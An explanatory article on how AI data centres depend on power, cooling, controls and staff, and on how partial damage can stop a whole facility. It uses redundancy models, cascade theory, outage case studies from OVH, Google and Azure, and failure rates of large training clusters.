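# Physical resilience of AI data centres and how partial damage can disable a whole facility

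## What does an AI data centre need in order to run?

An AI data centre is a facility used mainly to train or run artificial-intelligence models on large numbers of specialised chips. The chips need electricity, cooling, data links, control systems and staff, and most of these also depend on one another. Several analysts therefore claim that losing a small part of such a facility can stop all of it, including undamaged computers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* makes this claim about cooling and electrical equipment. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, lists the integration of a data centre's systems as a weakness, along with its size and fixed location. Mint's *Decoded* paraphrases the argument as being that damage to power distribution or cooling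 can disable a site whose servers still work. The question became urgent in 2026, when Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf and, as Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026) reported, data centres became the latest targets of the Russian and Ukrainian air campaigns.

AI data centres train models and run the finished models to answer requests, which is called inference. For training, operators connect many chips over a fast network into a cluster that works on one job. Thousands of chips then run in lockstep, each doing the same computation on different data (Song, Kong and colleagues, *From Grid to Chip*, 2026). Inference is steadier and closer to a public utility. Jabbour's World Economic Forum article, *When data centres become targets*, cites a McKinsey estimate that inference will overtake training as the main workload of AI data centres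 by 2030. If that is right, outages will more often interrupt a service than delay a research project.

### How large and how expensive

The research group Epoch AI counts buildings as one AI data centre if they are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, and share a hardware owner or an operator. The industry measures a data centre's size in megawatts (MW) of electrical power. Large sites draw hundreds of megawatts, and several announced sites approach or exceed 1,000 MW. A 1,000 MW site would draw more than a sixth of the Republic of Ireland's peak demand in 2024, which was 5,600 MW according to figures collected by Song and colleagues. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Capacity is also concentrated, with 13 large American sites holding about 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered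 worldwide by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

Building a data centre in the United States costs between $9.3 million and $15 million per megawatt, with an average of about $11.7 million, according to a benchmark from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield that Jabbour cites. At that average, a 500 MW site would cost nearly $6 billion, excluding chips. Song and colleagues list costs of $14–18 million per megawatt in Tokyo and $6–7 million in Mumbai.

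### Electricity, from the grid to the chip

A site that needs more than 100 MW should connect to the transmission grid, the high-voltage network that moves power in bulk, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). The electrical layout beyond that connection is fairly standard, and *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026) sets it out as a generic design for planners.

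At the site's substation, large transformers lower the voltage to a medium level, commonly between 12 and 35 kilovolts. Switchgear (the breakers and switches that route current and isolate faults) then feeds the power to a series of identical blocks. Each block has its own smaller transformer, switchboard, standby generator, batteries and distribution units, which pass power to the racks, the cabinets that hold the computers. A conventional rack converts the supply to 48-volt direct current, and further converters lower it to less than one volt at the chip. Delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current, so a rack that drew a megawatt at 48 volts would need about 20,000 amperes. Designers are therefore moving to 800 volts inside the rack.

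When the grid fails, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over within milliseconds, but it lasts only a short time. It consists of a converter from alternating to direct current, a battery, and a converter back to alternating current. If the failure persists, the standby generator starts and a transfer switch connects the block to it. Most data centres aim for at least 12 hours of backup power and water, according to Simonovich and Beato's *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure*.

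Each of these parts depends on others. The UPS needs the generator to start before the battery runs down. The generator needs fuel, a charged starter battery and a control signal that the grid has failed. Power electronics also need cooling, because every conversion wastes some energy as heat. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a UPS that is 94% efficient. At that efficiency, a UPS supplying 100 MW of computers would release more than 6 MW of heat. At 99%, which *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) takes as best practice, it would still release about 1 MW.

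Some newer designs put batteries in the racks instead of using a central UPS. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that this could save about 10% of the energy that power delivery consumes, and suggests that it could also improve reliability. A failed battery would affect one rack instead of many. But rack batteries don't power pumps elsewhere in the building, which need their own protected supply.

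For 100 MW of computing, Challa and colleagues count 40 blocks in seven halls, with 40 standby generators, 160 UPS modules and 480 distribution units. For 500 MW, they count 34 halls and five times as many of everything else.

### Heat, from the chip to the open air

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. In an older data centre, air handlers blow cool air through racks that each draw 7–10 kilowatts (kW). Ko and colleagues report that AI racks draw 30 to more than 100 kW, and Zhang and colleagues expect the next generation to draw up to 130 kW. Air cannot carry heat away fast enough at these power levels, so operators have turned to liquid cooling.

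The usual arrangement is direct-to-chip cooling. Coolant runs through a cold plate, a metal block that sits on the processor, and carries heat out of the rack to a coolant distribution unit. This unit contains pumps and a heat exchanger, which transfers the heat to a separate water loop that serves the whole building. That water carries the heat to equipment that releases it outdoors. In one of Ko and colleagues' warm-water examples, the building's water arrives at 45 °C and the coolant enters the rack at 47 °C, a margin of two degrees. In *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System*, written for the data-centre company Equinix, Schulz and Ye (2026) describe a chain of four layers and stress that temperature, pressure and flow have to match along it.

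A hall with liquid cooling still needs air handlers, because cold plates cover the processors while memory, power supplies and other small parts release heat into the room. In their example, Ko and colleagues assume that 5% of a rack's heat escapes this way. For a 100 kW rack, that is 5 kW, at least half of what a whole older rack gave off.

Data centres release their heat outdoors mainly through cooling towers, which evaporate water, or dry coolers, which work like a car radiator and evaporate none. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, add cooling when the weather is too warm for either. Zhang and colleagues simulated both systems with weather data from 57 cities. With cooling towers, a site in any climate zone could run almost all year without chillers if the water entering its racks was at 33 °C. With dry coolers, the water had to be at 49 °C, which is hotter than many systems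 allow. The cooling towers used between 0.38 and 2.63 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, or 0.9 to 6.3 million litres a day at a steady 100 MW. Reducing a site's dependence on the water supply therefore often increases its dependence on electricity for chillers, at least in hot places and with today's coolant temperatures.

Pumps, fans and chillers all run on electricity, and liquid-cooled servers can tolerate only a very short pump stoppage. The engineering society ASHRAE gives a time constant of 5 to 10 minutes for air-cooled servers, a measure of how slowly they warm up. Liquid-cooled servers at full load began to slow down about 30 seconds after the coolant stopped flowing. Those measurements come from servers with far less powerful processors than today's, and ASHRAE asks for new measurements. *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, which reports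 another experiment, found that a liquid cooling failure can shut down a data centre in less than a minute.

If backup batteries power the chips but not the cooling pumps, the chips can keep running for only a very short time. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, lists shorter running time on an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) among the new concerns with liquid cooling.

### Network, controls, fire protection, water and staff

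A data centre's internal network of switches and cables joins the chips into a cluster, and external fibre routes bring in data and requests. The switches are a kind of computer, so they draw on the same power and cooling as the chips they connect.

The building control system consists of sensors, controllers and software that start pumps, open valves and transfer electrical loads. Mondaq's *Why Data Centers Are High-value Targets For Cyber Attacks* describes how this technology tightly integrates power distribution, cooling, building management and backups. Simonovich and Beato recommend that operators monitor these systems together, because serious anomalies are easier to spot that way. Spare equipment also depends on the controls. ICT Today (2025) describes liquid-cooling systems with two pumps and automatic switchover, where the second pump helps only if a sensor detects the loss of flow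 and a controller responds. The controllers themselves need electricity and usually some cooling.

Fire protection needs power for its detectors and, where it uses sprinklers, water under pressure. Evaporative cooling also uses water, and the pumps that bring water to the site need electricity. Fire protection can also damage the facility. Amazon reported that firefighting after the March 2026 strikes caused further water damage.

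Staff operate and repair all of this, and they need safe access, working communications and the right skills. Skills are currently a constraint. *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance* (Davis, 2026) reports that liquid cooling spread faster than the standards and good practice for operating it, and that sites came to differ in their designs, coolant chemistry and maintenance procedures. Liquid cooling also blurs the division of labour between facilities teams, who used to look after the building, and IT teams, who looked after the servers, because a coolant loop runs through both.

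### Four kinds of dependence

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001, excerpted by Penn State World Campus) sorted the links between infrastructures into four classes. They wrote about whole sectors such as railways and electricity, but the classes fit the systems inside a building just as well. They also distinguished dependence, which runs one way, from interdependence, which runs both ways (quoted in Petit and Lewis, 2015).

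- **Physical:** one system needs the material output of another. Coolant pumps need electricity, and the power electronics that supply it need cooling. Since each needs the other, this pair is interdependent.
- **Cyber:** a system's state depends on information. A standby pump stays idle until a controller sends the signal to start.
- **Geographic:** one local event can change the state of several systems because they are close together. Two separate power cables that share a trench can both fail in one flood, although neither has any effect on the other.
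- **Logical:** the link runs through something else, usually human decisions and rules. A cooling plant may be in working order while a safety rule keeps technicians out of the hall until an inspector has cleared it.

The classes overlap. The logical class is the hardest to assess. It covers staffing, training, contracts and regulation, none of which appears on an electrical diagram. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that analysts tend to label it "human factors" and analyse it no further.

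### Spare equipment: N, N+1 and 2N

Engineers describe redundancy relative to N, the minimum equipment needed to carry the load. Challa and colleagues' 100 MW design needs about 150 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of transformer capacity, and each large transformer set provides 50 MVA, so N is three. If the site has only three sets, losing one removes a third of its capacity.

N+1 means four sets, so one can fail or be out of service for maintenance without affecting the load. If one fails while another is under maintenance, the site is one set short. 2N means six sets in two groups of three, with each group able to carry the whole load alone. Many servers have two power cords so that each server can draw on two separate paths.

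A single site can have different levels of redundancy in different places. Challa and colleagues include a spare among the large transformers, but their basic design has one standby generator per block, which is N. They warn that planners have to judge redundancy along the whole path, not from one duplicated component. The same levels apply to cooling loops, pumps and heat exchangers. Data Center Dynamics' *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking* advises operators to keep these fully independent of one another. Published standards build on these levels to grade entire facilities.

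Extra units protect mainly against the failure of a single machine. If two pumps get their power from the same switchboard, both stop when it fails. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts that were supposed to be independent.

### Zones and regions

Cloud companies apply the same thinking to groups of data centres. An availability zone is a unit of one or more data centres that is meant to fail independently of other zones nearby, and a region is a group of zones. Amazon Web Services has 39 regions, each with at least three zones, according to SecurityWeek's *Iranian Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Highlight Industry’s Vulnerability to Physical Disasters*. The zones in a region are physically separate but within 100 km of one another, so delays between them are short enough for them to work closely together.

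Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told SecurityWeek that Amazon has generally arranged its services so that losing one data centre matters little, because others in the zone take over its work. He added that losing several could leave too little capacity for all the work.

The arrangement also assumes that zones fail separately. If each of three zones has a 1 in 100 chance of being down on a given day, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three are down together is 1 in a million. If a single event, such as a regional power failure, also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping all three at once, a total outage becomes about a hundred times as likely, and better equipment inside each zone would barely change the figure. Distance between zones protects against a fire or a burst pipe, but much less against anything that covers 100 km. Jabbour points out that in March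 2026 physical attack impaired more than one zone in the same region.

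## How can damage to one part stop the whole facility?

Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, listed three weaknesses of data centres: their size, their fixed location and the integration of their systems. The first two make a site hard to defend. Data centres have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet (9,300 square metres), those for frontier AI can be much larger, and none of them can be moved away from danger. The integration of their systems determines how much else stops when one part breaks.

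Writing from inside the industry, Kleyman (2026) similarly argues in *The New Front Line* that data centres are among the best-engineered environments in the world, with redundant power paths and layered cooling, yet can be astonishingly fragile when the wrong event occurs. Interdependence makes them efficient and lets them grow, but it can also magnify a local incident.

Both descriptions can be true of the same building, because spare equipment does little against a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both the main equipment and its spares.

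### Systems in series, spares in parallel

Suppose a hall needs power, cooling and a network, and each works 99.9% of the time. Engineers say these systems are in series, however they are physically arranged, because the hall needs all of them. If they fail independently, all three are working for 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 of the time, or about 99.7%. Each system is down for just under 9 hours a year, and the hall for about 26. With ten such systems in series, each still working 99.9% of the time, the hall would be down for about 87 hours a year.

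Spares have the opposite effect. Suppose two halls can each do the whole job, an arrangement engineers call parallel, and each is down 1% of the time. The service stops only when both are down, which happens 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time. That is about 53 minutes a year, compared with about 88 hours for a single hall.

As with availability zones, the second calculation holds only if the halls fail independently. The usual way to relax that assumption is the beta-factor model. It divides the failures of each unit into two groups, those that affect only that unit and those whose cause stops the other units as well. The Greek letter β stands for the shared part. If each hall is down for a fraction *q* of the time, the chance that both are down is roughly

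βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The term on the left is the probability of a shared failure, which disables both units at once and so is not multiplied by a second probability. The squared term is the probability that two separate failures coincide. If *q* is 1% and a tenth of failures are shared (β = 10%), the two terms are 0.1% and 0.008%, and the probability of a total outage is about 0.11%. That is about eleven times the 0.01% it would be if all failures were independent.

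| Arrangement | Share of failures with a common cause | Everything down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hall | – | 1% | 88 |
| Two halls | none | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| Two halls | 10% | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| Three halls | 10% | 0.10% | 8.8 |
| Two halls | 1% | 0.02% | 1.7 |

Removing most of the common causes of failure helps far more than adding a third hall, which would stop for the same reasons as the other two. Finding those causes means looking for what the halls share, such as a substation, a control program, a model of chiller with the same factory settings, a maintenance crew or a wall.

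The model is crude. It treats every shared cause as stopping all the units, so it is too pessimistic about events that stop only two out of three. β is hard to measure because the events it describes are rare, and the 10% used here is only an illustration. Annual averages also don't show how long each outage lasts, which matters for physical damage. An average of 9.5 hours a year could mean one 9.5-hour outage every year or a four-day outage once a decade, and fires and floods cause the longer kind.

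In these terms, Martin's "integrated systems" can do harm by putting more systems in series or by raising β. Integration doesn't have to do either. For example, a control system that detects a failed pump and starts another is also a form of integration.

### What network theory adds

The arithmetic above treats failures as single events, so it leaves out faults that pass from one system to another and back. The best-known model of such faults is in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010). Its example is a power network and a communication network, in which the computers need electricity from the power stations and the power stations need the computers for control.

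In the model, each network has the same number of nodes, joined at random. Every node in one network depends on exactly one partner in the other, and the partner depends on it. A node works only if its partner works and if it still has a connection, through other nodes, to the main cluster of its own network. The cascade then goes as follows:

1. Some nodes in network A fail at random, and their partners in network B fail with them.
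2. The loss breaks network A into pieces. Nodes outside its largest piece stop working, and so do their partners in B.
3. Those losses break up network B, which cuts off more nodes, whose partners in A then stop.
4. The process repeats until nothing more breaks off.

For two random networks with the same average number of links per node, *k*, the result comes down to one equation. If *p* is the share of nodes that survive the initial damage and *S* the share still working at the end, then

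S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a surviving node belongs to the main cluster of one network. It is squared because the node and its partner must both belong. For a network that depends on no other, the equation is the same without the square.

That square has a large effect. Suppose that nodes have four links on average. A single network that loses 39% of its nodes at random still has about 54% working, and part of it stays connected until three quarters of the nodes are gone. Two interdependent networks collapse completely at a loss of about 39%, when the share of nodes still working drops from 31% to zero. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes this as an abrupt collapse, in contrast to the continuous transition of an isolated network. An operator monitoring the performance of an interdependent system would get little warning before it collapsed.

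Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the nodes with very many links, make a single network more robust against random failures but lose this advantage when two networks depend on each other. A hub in one network may depend on a node in the other that has only one or two links, and the hub stops working when that node gets cut off.

A data centre differs from the model, mostly in ways that make it more resilient. A server in a well-designed hall has two power cords, so unlike a node in the model, it does not depend on a single partner. Batteries can keep the load running for minutes after the grid fails, whereas failure in the model is instantaneous. A hall with its own transformer, generator and cooling can keep working after it loses contact with the rest of the site, while in the model anything outside the main cluster stops working. The model's sharp threshold is also a property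 of very large networks, and a building has at most some thousands of relevant parts, which engineers have connected deliberately.

A building can fare worse than the networks modelled by Buldyrev and colleagues, for two reasons. The model removes nodes at random, but a fire or a burst pipe damages neighbouring machines together, and a machine's spare is often next to it. The model's random networks also have many routes, whereas a building may have a few pieces of equipment through which everything passes.

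Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested how much the conclusion depends on such details. They coupled a 2,383-node model of the Polish power grid to a communication network of similar shape, made 5% of the nodes fail at random and varied the share of nodes linked across the two networks. Under Buldyrev's rules, more coupling always made the failures worse. They then used a more realistic model, in which electricity reroutes when a line fails and can overload other lines, and operators use the communication network to see overloads and reduce supply or demand in time.

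They ran the realistic version in three variants:

- **Ideal:** communication nodes have reliable batteries and survive a power failure. More coupling made the grid more robust.
- **Non-ideal:** communication nodes fail with a probability that depends on how much load the local grid has lost. More coupling still helped.
- **Vulnerable:** generators and loads stop immediately when their communication node fails. More coupling did harm, as in Buldyrev's model.

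The value of connecting a machine to a control system depends on what happens when the control system fails. The connection is worth having if the machine keeps running or the controller has its own battery. If the machine stops, the connection lets failures spread. Korkali and colleagues regard this vulnerable arrangement as unrealistic for power grids, since industry standards aim to prevent it. Their result comes from simulations of one kind of infrastructure and does not automatically apply to buildings. But it is a good reason to check, after any accident, whether machines kept running when their controls failed. In at least one recent data-centre outage, the equipment behaved as in the vulnerable arrangement.

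### Fire, and backup power that stays on

At 00:35 on 10 March 2021, an alarm went off at a data centre of the French cloud company OVHcloud in Strasbourg. Fires had broken out almost simultaneously in a UPS and in the lead batteries connected to it, which were in a different room. The fullest account is *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) by BEA-RI, France's investigation office for industrial accidents. The investigators could not establish the cause, but they listed three possibilities, which were moisture, a fault connected with maintenance on the UPS, and operation of the UPS outside its normal range.

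Smoke reached detectors on every floor of the OVH building within 15 minutes. OVH had designed the building to cool its servers cheaply with a flow of outside air, and the smoke spread through the same openings as the air. The site had no automatic extinguishing system. The first floor was on fire by 01:28, and the whole building was on fire by about 02:00.

Firefighters had arrived at 00:59, but they saw electric arcs and could not safely use large amounts of water until the power was off. This took about an hour and a half, largely because of equipment that was there to keep the site running:

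- The site had no easily accessible master switch, so the grid company had to cut the supply from a substation further upstream, which it did at 01:50.
- The standby generators would start automatically when the grid supply failed, so OVH's staff had to disable them first.
- The batteries went on supplying power for roughly 20 minutes after everything else was off.

BEA-RI estimates that the site was not electrically safe until about 02:30, when the fire was already spreading to neighbouring buildings. It concluded that redundant power supplies and backup generators, though essential in normal times, can obstruct the emergency services if nobody has planned how to turn them off.

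The fire destroyed one building and four of the twelve rooms in another. A third building, behind walls designed to resist fire for two hours, suffered less damage, even though people had left some of the fire doors open during the evacuation. A fireboat with large pumps helped stop the spread. Firefighters put the fire out at 10:02, and nobody was hurt.

The outage extended beyond the parts of the site that burned. OVH's staff had cut backup power to the three other working buildings at 01:28, and after the fire the company kept all the site's utilities off until it had completed safety checks. OVH's founder, Octave Klaba, said soon afterwards that eight rooms of the second building and two further data centres on the site were unharmed, according to TechRadar's *OVH has a hunch about what caused the fire*. Their servers had nevertheless stopped. At the peak, about 3.6 million websites and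 about 18% of the internet addresses that OVH had recently been using were unavailable.

OVH (2022) disputed some of these findings in a reply to the investigators. It said firefighters had two hydrants available, while BEA-RI had counted one. BEA-RI had also written that the battery rooms should have met fire-resistance requirements. OVH replied that the battery room had walls rated for two hours and a door rated for one, equivalent to what the rules required. This second disagreement probably matters less than it seems, because BEA-RI itself doubted that compliant battery rooms would have changed the outcome. The UPS caught fire at nearly the same moment, in a room that the rules did not explicitly cover. OVH largely agreed with BEA-RI on the more important point, that automatic extinguishing could have limited the spread, but added that no regulation had required it to install any.

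A fire can also turn an outage into a permanent loss of data, as happened in 2025 when a battery fire struck South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon and backups were missing. Redundant power and cooling help keep a service running, but they do not replace a copy of the data stored elsewhere.

### Water, and the shutdown of healthy equipment

Google's cloud region in Paris consists of three buildings with independent power, cooling and networking. On 25 April 2023 a cooling pipe leaked in one of them, in a part that Google did not occupy. Water entered a UPS room and led to a fire. Google Cloud's incident report (2023) describes what followed almost minute by minute. Much of the equipment that stopped was still in working order.

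Google's engineers learned of the leak after 45 minutes. About an hour later, they decided to turn off the group of servers nearest to the water as a precaution, which took 58% of the virtual machines in that zone out of service. They learned of the fire in the battery room only after that. The building's fire suppression system then ran out of water, and the fire department ordered the entire building to be shut down. The shutdown began a little over six hours after the leak.

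The region's design should have handled the damage up to this point. One of the three buildings was off, and the other two had their own power, cooling and networks. But many services failed across the whole region because a database had been placed incorrectly.

The database, an internal version of Google's Spanner, holds information that most of the region's other services need to run. It keeps three copies and works as long as at least two can reach each other. If each copy is in a different building, the database survives the loss of any one building. But Google had put two of the copies in the building that shut down. The third copy was undamaged, but the database could not run on it alone.

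Other failures followed from this one:

- The service that checks users' identities and permissions depended on the database. After the database returned, Google kept this service off for almost two more hours. It had missed 13 hours of updates, and a user whose access someone had revoked in the meantime might have got back in.
- Google stores some disks twice, in different zones. None of these had both copies in the affected building, so every one should have remained usable. But the system recorded in the database which disks were in use and where, and without it the 79% with one copy in that building became read-only.
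- Some functions of Google's worldwide management console collect information from every region. When Paris did not answer, they failed instead of returning what they had from elsewhere. Customers on other continents noticed, until engineers removed Paris from the list of regions about four and a half hours after the shutdown began.

The database was down for nearly 14 hours, and most of the region had recovered about 20 hours after the building shut down. The servers closest to the leak never went back into service. Smoke had left greasy soot on them, and workers had to take the racks apart, clean them and reassemble them before Google could turn the servers on to recover the data, but no customer lost any.

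In Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly's classification, this accident began with a geographic dependence, because the water and the batteries were in the same building. The fire department's authority over the site, a logical dependence, extended its effects from one room to the whole building. A cyber dependence then spread them to two buildings that the water never reached. Inspecting pipes and cables would not have revealed that last link. Google's remedies included auditing where the copies were in every region and adding automated tests to verify that critical services respect the physical boundaries.

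### Cooling that does not restart

The accident at Microsoft's Azure cloud in Sydney on 30 August 2023 began when the voltage on the utility line dropped briefly after an electrical storm. According to Microsoft, as quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, the cooling plant for the two affected halls had seven chillers, with five running and two on standby (N+2 in the notation of the previous section). All five running chillers faulted, and only one of the standby units worked.

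The halls needed five of the seven chillers, so the design could cope with losing any two, but six were lost. If each chiller had an independent 1% chance of being out of action, the chance of six or more being out together would be about seven in a trillion. That figure is not the true risk, because the failures were not independent and one dip in voltage reached every chiller that was running.

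The outage then developed slowly. The timeline that Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) reproduces gives these steps:

| Time after the voltage drop | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Five chillers fail to restart |
| 1 hour 49 minutes | Monitoring alerts the storage and database teams to failures |
| 2 hours 34 minutes | Repeated attempts to restart the five chillers have not succeeded |
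| 2 hours 53 minutes | Microsoft decides to shut down the equipment in both halls |
| 11 hours 48 minutes | All but two of the affected database nodes are back |

Microsoft shut down the halls to protect the hardware from heat. According to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney*, services were offline for up to 46 hours. Information Age lists the airline Jetstar, the accounting-software maker MYOB and two banks among the customers affected. A voltage dip triggered the outage, but most of the downtime resulted from events after the power had returned to normal.

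In its preliminary report, Microsoft said staff could not restart the chillers in time because the night team was too small for a campus of that size and the emergency procedures made no provision for an incident on this scale. Microsoft later qualified the point about staffing. According to Data Center Dynamics, Michael Hughes, who ran the company's data-centre operations in the region, explained that the three people mentioned in the report were only those available to reset chillers. On this later view, changing the restart sequence in the emergency procedures may have been a better remedy than adding staff. The two explanations are compatible, because three people can be too few to restart every chiller in time but enough if they know which one to restart first.

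A similar failure occurred on 15 July 2026, when the voltage at a data centre in the Netherlands that hosts Google services dropped for three milliseconds. Breakers tripped on both of the site's utility feeds, A and B, and backup machines were supposed to take over. The incident report by Google Cloud (2026) shows two separate chains of failure.

The electrical failure at Google stayed small. Backup for feed B took over without interruption, but backup for feed A failed because of faulty components, so three rows of servers switched from A to B. Two rows transferred successfully. The third drew more power than its breaker allowed, so the breaker tripped and the row lost all power. Google traced the overload to a discrepancy in how it had distributed equipment between the feeds. The same mechanism appears on a larger scale in Korkali and colleagues' grid simulations. When one path fails, its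 load moves to another and may overload it.

The cooling failure disabled the hall. The chillers still had power, but the controller that should have restarted the water pumps had gone offline when the voltage fell. Without the pumps no water flowed, so the chillers shut down. A second cooling source was out of use because of construction work. After about two hours the hall had reached 44 °C. Some machines had already shut themselves down, and engineers turned off the others they could reach. Cooling returned only after somebody switched the pumps from automatic to manual, four hours and forty minutes after the voltage drop. The outage lasted almost 15 hours, although it affected only three specialised services and a few dozen customers.

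Here the pumps stopped when they lost their controller's signal, as in the vulnerable variant of the simulations. As an immediate repair, the facility's staff gave the chiller controllers their own small portable UPS.

The Sydney and Netherlands sites both had spare machines, but the spares could not work under the conditions that had stopped the first ones. Redundancy in a facility's design may also be unavailable on a particular day, because a unit is out for maintenance or the load has grown beyond what the other path can carry. Both sites had some time to respond because the halls took hours to overheat. Liquid-cooled servers would leave almost no time for manual restarts, since they begin to slow down about half a minute after coolant stops flowing.

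A cooling failure can have effects well beyond computing when a hall serves one important customer. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data centre interrupted trading at CME, the American derivatives exchange.

### How often do faults stay contained?

These accidents show that partial damage can stop a whole facility, but they are a biased sample and cannot show how often this happens. A fault confined to one cabinet rarely leads to an official investigation, and operators have little reason to publish a long report on a generator that started as planned.

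The limited evidence on fires suggests that most are contained. After the Strasbourg fire, Data Center Dynamics reported that the Uptime Institute had collected details of 25 data-centre fires over many years, 14 from public records and 11 from its own database of incidents at member sites. Most were quickly isolated and extinguished, and uncontrolled fires were extremely uncommon, especially at large sites. The count is a minimum because it includes only reported fires. It also can't be converted into a risk per site without knowing how many data centres operated over the same years, and for how long. All 25 fires predate the recent growth in the size and power density of AI facilities.

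A failure can also be partly contained. Google Cloud's *Multiple GCP services impacted in the europe-west3-c zone* (2024) describes how a power failure in one building of its Frankfurt region weakened the building's cooling in October 2024. As in Sydney, the fault spread from one system to another, but the operator shut down only part of one zone to prevent heat damage, and the incident ended in less than eight hours. The failure cascaded within the building but had only a local effect on the region.

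On 20 October 2026, an external power disturbance made the workloads in one of Google's London zones unavailable. The workloads moved to unaffected zones and other regions, as designed. The move temporarily caused delays and higher error rates across the rest of the London region, even though the zones that took over were undamaged. Google resolved the main impact in 6 hours and 8 minutes (Google Cloud, 2026).

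## Are AI clusters more fragile than ordinary cloud computing?

The work in Google's London zone could move elsewhere because a cloud data centre mostly runs many separate programs. If a server fails, only the programs on it stop, and the operator restarts them somewhere else. Training a large AI model is one job spread over thousands of chips, and usually none can make progress unless all are working.

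### Why one failed chip stops the rest

Most large training runs are synchronous, meaning that all the chips finish one step before any of them begins the next. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe training at Meta on about 98,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip). A step there took about 20 seconds and went as follows:

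1. Each group of chips, which together hold one copy of the model, takes its own batch of training data.
2. The chips calculate the model's errors on that batch, then work backwards to find how each of the model's internal numbers should change to reduce them. Engineers call these proposed changes gradients.
3. Chips in different groups exchange their gradients and add them up.
4. Every chip uses the total to update its part of the model. All the copies are then identical again, and the next step begins.

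A failure spreads when the chips add up their gradients, because the total is incomplete until every chip has contributed. If a chip, cable or switch has failed, the working chips wait, often for several minutes, until the software times out. In most systems the operator then has to restart the whole job from the last checkpoint. The operator can't just leave out the failed chip, because the communication software usually needs a complete list of participants at the start, so every chip has to set up its connections again.

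A failed cooling loop has the same effect on a larger scale. If it serves a few racks, the chips in them slow down or switch off, and thousands of other chips working on the same job have to wait, even though their own cooling works. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 models, reports that even a single slow chip can slow down thousands of others.

Some faulty chips keep running and produce wrong numbers, which then enter the total that all the chips use. In a Meta job on about 32,000 chips, numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, and Salpekar and colleagues traced all of them to seven servers. Finding the cause took several hours to several days each time.

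### Failures become more frequent as clusters grow

Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. Over 54 days the job stopped 466 times, of which 47 were planned, for example to update firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The individual chips were not especially unreliable, since 419 interruptions in 54 days across all the chips averages one per chip every 5.8 years.

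Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, measured how this grows with the size of a job. They analysed 11 months of data from two Meta research clusters with 24,000 chips between them, covering four million jobs. If servers fail independently, the average time between failures is

1 / (number of servers × failures per server per day)

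in days. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day, with eight chips in each server. A job on 16,384 chips uses 2,048 servers, so it could expect about 13 failures a day, or one every 1.8 hours.

| Chips in the job | Average time between interruptions | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | About 10 hours | Kokolis and colleagues, observed |
| 16,384 | 1.8 hours | Kokolis and colleagues, projected |
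| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, observed |
| About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | Salpekar and colleagues, calculated from their rate per server |
| About 100,000 | 18 minutes | Salpekar and colleagues, estimated |
| 131,072 | 14 minutes | Kokolis and colleagues, projected |

The trend is clear, but the individual figures are less certain than they look. Meta's 32,000-chip job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, well below the rate for Llama 3. At that rate, and with eight chips per server, a job on 100,000 chips would stop about every 50 minutes instead of every 18. Kokolis and colleagues report an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips, but their own formula gives about 29 hours.

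Smaller clusters have the same problem in a milder form. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a model on 480 chips, with hardware trouble almost every week and four spare servers kept ready. For a cluster with tens of thousands of chips, *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the chance of a breakdown within three hours at 91%, counting chip failures alone. If failures are random, that means one about every 75 minutes on average.

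Newer chips don't necessarily fail less often. *Leto* (2026) cites a production study in which Nvidia's H100 had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the older A100, possibly because it has more memory. But many of the failures that stop a job don't damage the hardware. In 19 large jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures, and in a separate study of 256 chips it resolved 73%.

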